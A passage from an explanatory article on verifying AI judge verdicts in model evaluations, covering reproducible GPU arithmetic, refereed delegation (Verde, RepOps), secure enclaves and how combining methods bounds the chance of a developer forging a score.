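The auditor doesn't need the same hardware either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. In tests on parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, its results matched those from four types of GPU bit for bit. The program is slow, but an auditor could use it to check a random sample of verdicts.

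The parties can instead choose software whose results don't depend on the number of requests. Cankaya cites a speed loss of about 20% for one such system, though DeepSeek reports little loss with its V4 models. They can also use the integer version of the judge, because the order of addition doesn't change a sum of whole numbers.

*Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, describes ready-made software from the company Gensyn for repeatable runs. The software supports more than 40 open-source models and gives the same output on all supported hardware. Each run also produces a receipt that records the model, prompt, settings and output. Checking the receipt shows only that it is consistent and unaltered. To confirm that the model produced the output, the auditor has to run the job again.

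### Settling disagreements with a referee

If the developer and the auditor report different verdicts, the reader has to find out which is wrong. A reader without a powerful computer can use *refereed delegation*, in which two or more parties run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement by repeating only a small part of it.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted this method to machine learning. Suppose a judge writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. The developer reports "pass" and the auditor reports "fail". The dispute then proceeds as follows:

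1. Both parties send the referee hashes of their results after each token. The hashes match for the first 212 tokens and differ at token 213.
2. For token 213, both parties list every operation in the model, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee checks each list against the hash from the first step, so neither party can change its account.
3. The referee finds the first operation where the lists differ. Usually, both parties give the same inputs but different outputs.
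4. The referee repeats that operation, such as one matrix multiplication, and rejects the party whose output is wrong.

If the lists instead differ in an operation's type or inputs, the referee can settle the dispute from the agreed model and the earlier hashes without calculating anything. Arun and colleagues estimate that repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

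The method guarantees the correct result only if at least one party is honest. If the developer and the auditor agree on a false "pass", no dispute begins and the referee accepts it, so the developer should not choose the auditor. The two parties should also avoid sharing a data centre, where one fault or attacker could affect both.

Refereed delegation requires honest parties to get identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order of additions. RepOps roughly doubled the running time of Llama-3.1-8B on an A100, so two parties together use about four times the computation of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues put the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 10,000 times or more, but Sable has since reduced it to between 41 and 50 times. Refereed delegation therefore now has roughly a tenth of the overhead of a cryptographic proof.

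The 2025 version of RepOps worked on only one GPU per party and stored each number in four bytes. A 32-billion-parameter judge would therefore need 128 GB for its weights alone, more than any GPU in the tests could hold, though a judge that used integer arithmetic wouldn't need RepOps.

Gensyn uses Verde in a product called Judge. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* presents it as an alternative to closed judges, whose owners can change them without notice. In Judge's first application, language models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence appears step by step, and Judge then decides the answer. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes how the second party can do less work by checking a finished reply in a single pass through the model, as DeepProve and Sable do.

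Refereed delegation doesn't keep the outputs secret, because every party that runs the judge has to read them. The referee sees less, but the inputs to a disputed operation may still reveal something about the answer.

### Combining the methods

In the running example, the judge takes the most computation to prove, so a developer might prove the inference and grade the outputs in an enclave. As with two separate proofs, the enclave's attestation must then refer to the same output commitments as the inference proof.

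The score is only as secure as the weaker of the two methods. Let $\epsilon_F$ be the probability that the developer can pass off false outputs as the model's, and $\epsilon_G$ the probability that it can forge the grades. Either is enough to produce a false score, so the probability $\epsilon_S$ that the developer can produce one satisfies

$$\max(\epsilon_F,\epsilon_G)\;\le\;\epsilon_S\;\le\;\epsilon_F+\epsilon_G.$$

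If the inference proof has a soundness error of $2^{-103}$ and the developer has a 1% chance of forging an attestation, the probability of a false score is still about 1%. Similarly, a zero-knowledge proof of inference hides the outputs, but they can still leak from the enclave that grades them.

A proof of the inference is still useful because it lets the parties recover from a broken enclave. If researchers find a flaw in the enclave, the developer can have the same committed outputs regraded by another method. This doesn't work if the inference runs in the enclave and only the grading is proven. A developer could then forge an attestation that the model wrote 1,000 correct answers, and the proof that they were graded correctly would still be valid.

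The parties can make forgery harder by using two methods for the same step and accepting a grade only if both agree. For example, they could grade the outputs in both an Intel enclave and an AMD enclave. If the developer had an independent 1% chance of forging each attestation, it would have a 0.01% chance of forging both. In practice, the risks are related, since the memory attacks in *DDRop* and *TEE.fail* affect hardware from both companies. Schnabl and colleagues point out that using two enclaves also makes a leak more likely, because breaking either one exposes the secrets.

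For a stronger check, the developer commits to the enclave's 1,000 verdicts and then proves a random sample of them, as described earlier. The sample limits how many verdicts are likely to be false, even if the developer has broken the enclave. The enclave must run the same integer version of the judge as the proof, or some honest verdicts would fail the check.
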